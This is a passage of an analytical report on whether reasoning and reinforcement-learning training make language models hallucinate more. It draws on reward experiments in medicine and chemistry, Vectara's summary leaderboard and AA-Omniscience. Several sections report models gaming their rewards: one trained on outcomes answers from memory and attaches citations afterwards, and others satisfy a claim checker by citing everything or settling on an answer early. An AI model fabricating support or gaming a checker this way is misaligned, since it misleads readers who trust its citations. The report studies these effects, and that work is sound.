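|---|---|---|---|
| No GRPO, fine-tuning only | 69.64% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Correct answer only | 74.56% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Correct answer, relevant searches, few searches | 74.80% | 28.5% | 61.3 |
| As above, plus a score for supported claims | 74.95% | 12.8% | 74.2 |
| As above, with no credit for a correct answer unless every claim has support | 75.12% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

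The outcome reward added 5 points of accuracy and nearly doubled the share of fabricated claims. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, that share rose from 15.2% to 30.5%. The four trained versions share a starting point, so the differences between them come from the reward, apart from chance in the training runs. This is the strongest evidence in this section that an outcome reward can make a model less faithful to its sources.

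"Fabricated" is a harsh word for some of these claims, though. In one example, about a patient with diabetes and a previous heart attack, the model trained with the outcome reward recommended a suitable pair of drugs but cited a document for only one of its three claims. One of the two uncited claims, that a drug had cut major cardiovascular events by 38%, was false. The trial found a 14% reduction, and 38% was the drop in cardiovascular deaths. The other, about how weak a patient's kidneys can be before the drug becomes unsuitable, was broadly right. Both count as fabricated, although the first is a factual error and the second is a benign hallucination.

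The fabrication rate also doesn't separate missing citations from wrong ones. Across all the models that Chen and colleagues tested, 72% to 98% of claims had a citation, so missing citations could account for as many as 28 points of the fabrication rate for the model that cited least. GPT-5.5 also rated the medical correctness of the answers on a scale from 0 to 5. Under the outcome reward, that score rose from 3.78 to 4.38, while the score for support from the documents fell from 3.25 to 2.82. On open-ended consultations with patients, the model's safety score rose only from 50.5 to 51.3 out of 100. So the outcome reward made the model's answers harder to check without clearly making its advice worse.

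The model trained with the outcome reward seems to have learned to answer from memory and add citations afterwards. To test this, Chen and colleagues replaced the search results with documents found for other questions. The model still got 69.4% of its answers right, compared with 61.3% for the fine-tuned model and 58.5% for the model whose reward required support for every claim. The published drops in accuracy are less reliable, because the starting figures match the averages over the four full test sets, not the 800 questions used in this test. But the three scores with swapped documents can be compared with each other, and they show that the outcome reward made the model depend less on what it read. That helps when a search fails, but it is a risk when a reader trusts the citations.

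An outcome reward can improve a model even when the training problems are missing key information. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models that read both images and text, rewarding correct final answers on about 2,100 geometry problems. They replaced the diagrams with blank or randomly chosen images, so the models had to make up whatever the diagrams would have shown. Accuracy on normal problems still rose, in some cases by more than after normal training. Because the experiment changed the data and not the reward, it can't show that the reward made invention more common. It does show that outcome rewards can reinforce reasoning built on invented details, because a response sometimes reaches the right answer without the missing facts.

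Of all these tests, MedAgent-R1's is the most similar to Vectara's, since both count claims that the supplied documents don't support. But the mechanism probably doesn't carry over to R1's summaries. In the medical training, the model could earn its reward by ignoring the documents it was given, while DeepSeek's maths, coding and logic problems didn't include documents.

### Claims that don't affect the answer

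Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, found almost no effect of an outcome reward. They followed one chemistry model, Chem-R, through its training. The tasks include drawing a molecule from a description and working out which ingredients would produce it. In their thinking text, models often name functional groups, which are characteristic clusters of atoms such as a carboxylic acid. A program can check whether a molecule contains a given group. Li and colleagues counted a group as fabricated if it appeared neither in the question nor in the model's answer, nor in the reference answer where the task has one. They scored 16,107 responses at each stage:

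| Stage | Fabricated share of claims in thinking text |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model | 34.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning on chemistry with written-out reasoning | 22.1% |
| After GRPO that rewarded only answers | 22.6% |
| After further GRPO with a reward that checks the claims | 4.3% |

The chat model fabricated the most. Fine-tuning lowered the rate, and the outcome reward left it unchanged. If outcome rewards generally taught models to fabricate, the third stage should have had a clearly higher rate than the second.

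Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests why nothing changed. They took 669 correct responses and replaced the functional groups named in the thinking text with wrong ones, and only 5.1% of the answers became wrong. Making the same change in the question turned 41.3% wrong. Chem-R evidently works mostly from the question and makes little use of the groups it names. Correct and incorrect responses therefore contain similar amounts of fabrication, with average scores of 6.4 and 6.8 out of 100 on one of the tasks. A reward that depends on the answer can't distinguish responses with false groups from those without, so training on it shouldn't make false groups rarer or more common.

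Thinking text can affect the answer in other ways. Chem-R often drafts part of a molecule in a text notation before it answers. Replacing that draft with a wrong structure made 11.4% of the correct answers wrong, twice the effect of changing the group names in the same responses. An outcome reward should therefore discourage errors in the drafts somewhat, even though it does almost nothing to discourage errors in the prose.

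This helps reconcile the chemistry result with the medical one. In the medical training, the model could skip reading the documents carefully and still guess correctly from memory, so the outcome reward worked against faithfulness. In chemistry, a false group neither helped nor hurt the answer. The medical study also measured a summary that users read, while the chemistry study measured claims that appear only in the thinking text. A stable rate of fabrication in thinking text therefore doesn't rule out an increase in final answers.

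The chemistry figures cover only claims that use the groups and phrasings in the program's library. A chemist confirmed that 249 of the 257 extracted claims were real claims, but nobody counted the claims the program missed. The rate is a share of claims, so a model that makes more claims after training could produce more false ones per response at the same rate. Each stage is also a single trained model, so another run of the same training might have moved the rate up or down by more than half a point.

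### Rewards that check the claims

Chen et al. and Li et al. both gave credit for a correct answer only if the response contained no unsupported claim, and added a further reward for supported claims. The share of fabricated claims fell to 4.7% in the medical model and 4.3% in the chemistry model, with no loss of accuracy in either. Withholding credit mattered in the medical model, where rewarding supported claims alone reduced the share only to 12.8%.

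These results count against Yin and colleagues' view that a model can become more honest only at the expense of its abilities. In their experiment, preference training made the model invent fewer tools but lowered its SynTool score from 0.45 to 0.34. They applied this training after reinforcement learning had already taught the model to hallucinate, whereas the medical reward prevented the habit from forming. The medical model did show the trade-off when Chen and colleagues doubled the weight on supported claims. Its accuracy fell by about one point, and it began to hedge.

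A reward that checks claims may also teach a model to satisfy the checker. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by using a small classifier trained on medical text for the reward and GPT-5.5 as the judge. But both used the same definition of a fabricated claim, so part of the gain must come from the model learning to attach a citation to every claim. The rise in completeness, from 58.7 to 82.6, is better evidence of a real improvement because citations alone can't produce it.

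The chemistry result is less secure because Li and colleagues trained the final model only once and scored it with the same program that supplied its reward. They also noticed that a model can avoid a penalty by settling on an answer early and then describing it, because the program accepts any group that appears in the model's own answer. After the new training, the share of responses with the complete answer already in the thinking text rose from 14% to 22%.

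### Knowledge, abstention or answer format

Li and Ng applied a similar idea to general knowledge. Their method, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), makes two changes to GRPO, one of which is to the reward. A response earns 1 for a correct answer or 0 for an incorrect one, plus the average score of the sentences in its thinking text. A sentence scores 1 if the Wikipedia extracts supplied with the question support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither.

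FSPO also adjusts the training signal sentence by sentence. Ordinary GRPO reinforces a false sentence along with the rest of a successful response. FSPO reverses the sign of the advantage for that sentence, so training makes it less probable. It likewise reinforces a true sentence in a response that scored badly.

Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 questions that require several facts, along with 8,000 maths problems that had no evidence to check. These are the scores before and after, with higher scores better on every test:

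| Starting model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | 500 maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

These gains reflect the whole training, so they don't isolate the effect of the new reward. To do that, Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on the same questions with ordinary GRPO and an outcome reward. In another run, they added the sentence scores to the reward but left out the sentence-by-sentence adjustment. They report that FSPO stayed ahead of both on HaluEval-QA and the maths problems throughout training, which supports their claim that the new method is better. Their discussion doesn't compare the three runs with the base model's score of 48.0% before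 training, which is the comparison needed to tell whether the outcome reward increases hallucination. If ordinary GRPO also raised the score, it reduced hallucination on this test, but by less than FSPO did.

It is also unclear what the models learned. They can't have learned many new facts from 2,000 questions. Li and Ng varied the number of factual questions from 1,000 to 8,000, and the HaluEval-QA score stopped improving after 2,000. If the gain had come from new facts, more questions should have kept raising the score.

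Learning the answer format could explain much of the improvement on HaluEval-QA, since a base model often gives no recognizable choice. If 42% of the base model's outputs had no recognizable choice and 83% of the rest were correct, it would have scored the reported 48%, and training would have improved only how it presented its choices. The trained model's 83.0% also exceeds V3's 70.6% and o1's 70.2%. A model with 7 billion parameters is unlikely to store more facts than either, so it has probably learned something specific to the task.

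Abstention is another possible explanation, at least for TruthfulQA and probably HalluQA, where "I don't know" counts as truthful. Suppose that the evidence supports every sentence of a right response and contradicts every sentence of a wrong one. Before any adjustment of single sentences, a right response earns 2, a wrong one earns −1, and an abstention with neutral wording earns 0. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward for answering is

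2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1,

which is above zero only if *p* is more than one third. FSPO therefore penalizes wild guesses even though its answer reward is still 1 or 0. The truthfulness scores can't show whether the models became more accurate or more cautious. For that, Li and Ng would need to report correct, wrong and abstaining responses separately.

FSPO requires separating sentences that contradict the text from sentences that the text doesn't mention. The sentence scores came from HHEM, which gives a single score for support that doesn't clearly separate the two. HHEM is also strict about benign hallucinations, so it may penalize true sentences that go beyond the Wikipedia extracts. That could suit a model meant for summarizing, but on questions answered from memory it would discourage the model from recalling related facts.

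FSPO scores sentences in the thinking text, while the three hallucination tests score the final answer. Li and Ng also report that FSPO made the thinking text more factual than ordinary GRPO did, at a similar length. In chemistry, correcting the thinking text would improve the answers little, because the model hardly uses the groups it names. Factual questions seem different, because Gekhman and colleagues found that false facts in the thinking text were linked to wrong answers. A reward on the thinking text is therefore more likely to improve answers to factual questions than to chemistry problems, but it can do so only for facts the model already knows.

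## Does the gap persist in later models?

DeepSeek replaced both models soon after Vectara published its comparison. It released an updated chat model, V3-0324, in March 2025 and an updated reasoning model, R1-0528, in May. Vectara ran both through its original test, and by August 2025 its table had these rates for DeepSeek's models:

| Model | Type | Hallucination rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
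| DeepSeek-V2.5 | Chat | 2.4% | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 3.9% | 88.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Chat | 8.0% | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 14.3% | 77.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Reasoning | 7.7% | 138.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Both in one model | 5.5% | 78.0 |

The 10.4-point gap between V3 and R1 has disappeared in the updated models, where it is −0.3 points with a margin of error of about 2.6. R1 improving accounts for 6.6 points of the change, and V3 getting worse accounts for the other 4.1. Both shifts are larger than their margins of error. R1-0528 still hallucinates about twice as often as the original V3 did.

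R1-0528 also writes much longer summaries. If every word carries the same small risk of an unsupported claim, as in the earlier estimate for QwQ-32B-Preview, R1-0528 would fail about 4.4% of the time at V3-0324's length, compared with 8.0% for V3-0324. This is a crude estimate. Vectara lists how it called R1 but has no entry for R1-0528, so the extra length could also come from leftover thinking text, in which case the true rate would be lower still.

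V3-0324 is harder to explain because its hallucination rate is double V3's, even though it writes no long reasoning and its summaries are slightly shorter. If DeepSeek kept the same base model, a change in post-training must have caused the increase. DeepSeek may have carried some of R1's training over to the chat model, which would make V3-0324 a poor control for measuring the effect of reasoning training. Nobody has sorted V3-0324's errors into benign and non-benign ones, so the additional errors could also be harmless background details like those R1 added.

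The hallucination rates of DeepSeek's chat models alone range from 2.4% to 8.0%, a spread more than half as large as the original gap between V3 and R1. So a difference of a few points between a chat model and a reasoning model is no larger than that between two successive versions of the same chat model.

### Vectara's prediction

In February 2025, Vectara's Ofer Mendelevitch blamed R1's fine-tuning for its errors and told Semafor that DeepSeek "will fix it soon, I expect". R1-0528, released less than four months later, had a hallucination rate 46% lower than R1's, but still higher than the original V3's.

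His explanation also held up fairly well, since R1-0528 improved while still reasoning at length before answering. A DeepSeek reasoning model therefore doesn't have to fail 14% of these summaries. The rates alone aren't enough to tell whether the improvement came from better fine-tuning data, a different reward, or a smaller role for outcome rewards.

### The relaunched leaderboard

By late 2025 the best models had bunched together near the top of the old leaderboard, and Vectara replaced the test. The new one has 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, covering ten fields that include law, medicine, finance and technology. Vectara classes 3,939 of them as highly complex. One of the easier articles is a personal account of panic attacks. A harder one, from a computer chip's reference manual, explains which pins determine how the device starts up.

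With the larger sample, the margin of error on the gap between two models with hallucination rates near 10% is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 2.9 on the old set of 831 documents.

These are the rates Vectara gave at the relaunch, beside the same models' rates on the old leaderboard:

| Model | Old leaderboard | Relaunched leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
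| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.4% | Above 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high effort), 4.9% (minimal) | Above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Above 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | Above 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not listed | Above 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not listed | 13.6% |

Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, and Vectara puts DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral Large and IBM's Granite 4 not far behind. Vectara describes the models above 10% as notable thinking models, so the gap appears to have returned and spread to other developers.

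That conclusion would be premature because Vectara picked these models as examples and didn't pair them with chat models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3.2 can answer with or without thinking, and Vectara's announcement doesn't specify which mode it tested. If it tested V3.2 with thinking on, the low rate would be evidence against the pattern.

The new rates also aren't comparable with the old ones. Flash-Lite's rate barely changed, GPT-OSS-120B's rose at least fourfold, and R1's may have fallen, so no single factor would convert one leaderboard's rates into the other's. Several changes in the method could have contributed to these differences.

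Longer articles lead to longer summaries, and a single unsupported claim still fails the whole summary. The new prompt's limit of 20% of the source allows 400 words for a 2,000-word article. If the original V3 kept the risk per word implied by its old score of 3.9%, it would fail about 16.5% of summaries of that length. Vectara found that hallucination rates rise with the length and complexity of the article.

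The new ban on inference also matters, because a model breaks it even by correctly inferring something the manual leaves unstated. Models trained to reason may be especially prone to this, although Vectara didn't test that explanation.

Vectara also changed how it handles refusals. The old rates covered documents that every model had summarized, but each model's new rate covers whichever articles it summarized. If a model would summarize 10 of 100 articles unfaithfully but declines 5 of those 10, its rate falls from 10% to 5.3% (5 in 95). It would still just meet the 95% answer rate that Vectara requires for its list of the best models.

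Vectara has also changed its detector, which was HHEM 2.1 on the old leaderboard. According to a dev.co guide to the leaderboard, Vectara now uses HHEM 2.3, and the public version of HHEM 2.1 may perform differently. Vectara published the summaries from the old test but keeps the new articles private. This makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking surprising results such as GPT-5's. Vectara continued to update the leaderboard until at least May 2026.

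### When one model does both jobs

Same-base pairs are also harder to find among later models. DeepSeek offered V3 and R1 as separate models, but V3.1 and V3.2 can each answer with thinking on or off. In the August 2026 version of DeepSeek's largest model, users can set the reasoning to none, low, high or max, with high as the default, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*.

Both modes have had the same reasoning training, so comparing them can't show its effect. If outcome rewards raised a model's rate of unfaithful summaries from 3% to 8% in both modes, the comparison would show no gap. Comparing the model with its predecessor wouldn't isolate the effect either, because developers usually also change the data, the rewards and sometimes the base model.

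Vectara ran the Qwen3 models in its old table with thinking off, and most of them had hallucination rates between 2% and 4%. Those rates don't measure how often Qwen3 hallucinates with thinking on, and they can't be compared directly with QwQ-32B-Preview's 16.1%.

The University of Hong Kong published results for three models in two modes. It gives one score for avoiding factual errors and another for staying faithful, which concerns following the user's instructions and the supplied content. Higher is better for both:

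| Model | Factual score | Faithful score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus → with thinking | 64 → 73 | 96 → 92 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro → with thinking | 57 → 60 | 88 → 84 |
| GPT-5 Auto → GPT-5 Thinking | 68 → 72 | 100 → 100 |

Thinking raised the factual score in all three cases but never raised the faithful score. The original DeepSeek pair was similar, with R1 answering more SimpleQA questions correctly than V3 but writing less faithful summaries. This evidence is thin. Every faithful score in the university's table is a multiple of 4, which would fit a test of 25 tasks, so a four-point drop could come from a single task. GPT-5 Auto is also an imperfect control because it can switch to thinking.

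HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*, which presents the same results, concludes that reasoning models avoid hallucinations better than general-purpose ones, citing Qwen 3 with thinking as an example. But that model scored 65 overall, two points below GPT-4o and the same as DeepSeek-V3. The three pairs are better evidence than a ranking of unrelated models, and their overall scores changed by +3, −1 and +2.

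### What AA-Omniscience measures

The most extensive comparison of later models tests how well they recall facts from memory. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, runs the benchmark, which has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python libraries. According to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), an automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, discarded the ambiguous ones, and tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure they were hard enough. The error rates are therefore much higher than users would see with everyday questions.

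The models have no web search or other tools. The prompt tells them that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorts the answers into four groups. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, the answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is less precise than requested, and "28.0" is incorrect. An admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted.

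With *c* correct, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* unattempted answers, the benchmark's two main measures are

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

This hallucination rate measures guessing, so it can rise even if the model makes fewer false statements overall. The index subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so by the threshold rule, answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 50%. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth among 36 models at launch.

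The company's results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, gave each model's accuracy and hallucination rate as of March 2026. Multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the wrong answers as a share of all questions. For V3 that is 0.894 × 0.746, or 66.7%. The table below adds this figure. In each cell, the value before the arrow is for the chat model or for thinking off, and the value after it is for the reasoning model or for thinking on:

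| Model | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate models** | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 25.4% → 30.7% | 66.7% → 62.0% | 89.4% → 89.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 → R1-0528 | 22.2% → 31.0% | 59.7% → 58.0% | 76.7% → 84.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 16.8% → 23.1% | 58.9% → 68.6% | 70.8% → 89.2% |
| **One model, thinking off and on** | | | |
| Qwen3-235B, original version | 18.2% → 18.4% | 71.2% → 63.0% | 87.0% → 77.2% |
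| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.1% → 28.8% | 64.2% → 57.2% | 83.5% → 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.2% → 33.5% | 70.9% → 54.4% | 93.5% → 81.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | 20.8% → 27.3% | 52.4% → 69.1% | 66.1% → 95.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.1% → 37.6% | 64.0% → 32.0% | 90.2% → 51.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.0% → 40.0% | 40.9% → 27.7% | 65.9% → 46.1% |

### The DeepSeek and Qwen pairs

The SimpleQA scores of V3 and R1 didn't show whether R1's additional correct answers came with more false ones. On AA-Omniscience, R1 gave fewer wrong answers than V3, the chat model built on the same base. Its share of wrong answers was 4.7 points lower, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points, and its share of correct answers was 5.4 points higher. R1 abstained or gave a partial answer only slightly less often than V3, on 7.3% of the questions compared with 7.9%.

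In the updated pair, R1-0528's hallucination rate is 7.3 points higher than V3-0324's, but R1-0528 gave slightly fewer wrong answers overall. The rate is therefore a misleading guide to how many false statements to expect from these two models. V3-0324 left 18.1% of its answers partial or missing, compared with 11.0% for R1-0528, and most of R1-0528's additional attempts were correct.

V3-0324 also shows that wrong answers from memory and unfaithful summaries have little to do with each other. Its rate of wrong answers from memory was 7 points lower than the original V3's, but it produced twice as many unfaithful summaries. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of the lower hallucination rates among leading models on AA-Omniscience, at 47% with thinking and 51% without, but its rate on Vectara's new leaderboard exceeded 10%.

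The large Qwen3 model provides stronger evidence than any DeepSeek model that reasoning training increases hallucination. In the original version, users could turn thinking on or off, and turning it on reduced the share of wrong answers by 8 percentage points. Qwen released the July 2025 update as two separate models, an instruct (chat) model and a thinking model. The thinking model's share of wrong answers was 9.8 points higher than the chat model's, and its share of correct answers was 6.3 points higher. It abstained or answered partially on 8.3% of the questions, compared with 24.3% for the chat model.

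This resembles the invented pair in the first section, where the reasoning model knew more but also guessed more. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, the chat model scores slightly higher, at −42 versus −46. Since thinking had lowered the share of wrong answers in the earlier version, the increase probably came from how Qwen trained the two models. But the pattern doesn't hold across the smaller Qwen models from the same update. The thinking model's share of wrong answers was 3.5 percentage points higher than the chat model's at 4 billion parameters, and 8 points lower at 30 billion.

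### Thinking on and off across the benchmark

Picking a few models from a list of more than 200 could easily give a misleading impression. Artificial Analysis lists 45 models twice under the same name, once as a reasoning version and once as a non-reasoning version. Counting all of them gives:

| Compared with the non-reasoning version, the reasoning version had | Models |
|---|---|
| More correct answers | 39 of 45 |
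| Fewer wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 30 of 45 |
| A lower hallucination rate | 27 of 45 |

Most of these pairs are a single model run in two modes, but some, including the smaller Qwen3 models from July 2025, are separately trained versions. Several of the differences are too small to distinguish from chance, and results from related models by the same developer aren't independent evidence.

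Thinking nearly always improved recall, in line with Gekhman and colleagues' results, but its effect on false answers varied widely. It lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's share of wrong answers by 17 points and raised that of GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, by the same amount. In Z.ai's next two large models, thinking lowered the share, by 6 points for GLM-4.7 and 9 for GLM-5. Something in Z.ai's training must have changed how thinking affects the models' tendency to guess.

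None of these results measure how reasoning training affects both modes at once. V3.2 without thinking gave more wrong answers than the original V3, 70.9% compared with 66.7%. Some of V3.2's training might have made it guess more, with thinking compensating for this. But DeepSeek changed much else between the two versions, so the increase could have other causes.

### The newest models

DeepSeek's V4 models, released in April 2026, had even higher hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 94% for V4 Pro and 96% for V4 Flash at maximum reasoning effort, which means these models almost always answer when they don't know. V4 Pro's index was −10, compared with −21 for V3.2 with thinking.

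Together, the index and the rate imply that V4 Pro got about 43% of the questions right and 53% wrong, while V3.2 with thinking got 33% right and 54% wrong. V4 Pro's hallucination rate was 12 points higher, but its users wouldn't see more false answers, since the two models gave about the same number. The higher rate shows that V4 Pro rarely abstains on the questions it can't answer, which is what Kalai and colleagues would expect from a model trained without a penalty for wrong answers.

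DeepSeek's July 2026 update to V4 Flash suggests that a developer can reduce guessing without a larger model that knows more. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the update raised the index by 7 points to −16, entirely because the model hallucinated less. If its accuracy stayed at the 37% implied by the earlier figures, the hallucination rate fell from 96% to about 85%.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), without having become worse. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on it, 4% with high reasoning effort, while Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 91% on the earlier version, also with high effort. The question sets differ, but the drop is far too large to come from removing easy questions, so a reasoning model can evidently learn not to answer when it doesn't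 know.

A low hallucination rate comes with more unanswered questions. Argon's hallucination rate is 4%, but its net score (the new name for the index) isn't among the top three, the lowest of which is 46. It therefore answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly, and abstained or gave a partial answer on roughly half of them or more. Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon, another Google model, came closest to combining high accuracy with a low hallucination rate. Its hallucination rate was 11%, and it had the highest net score, 54.
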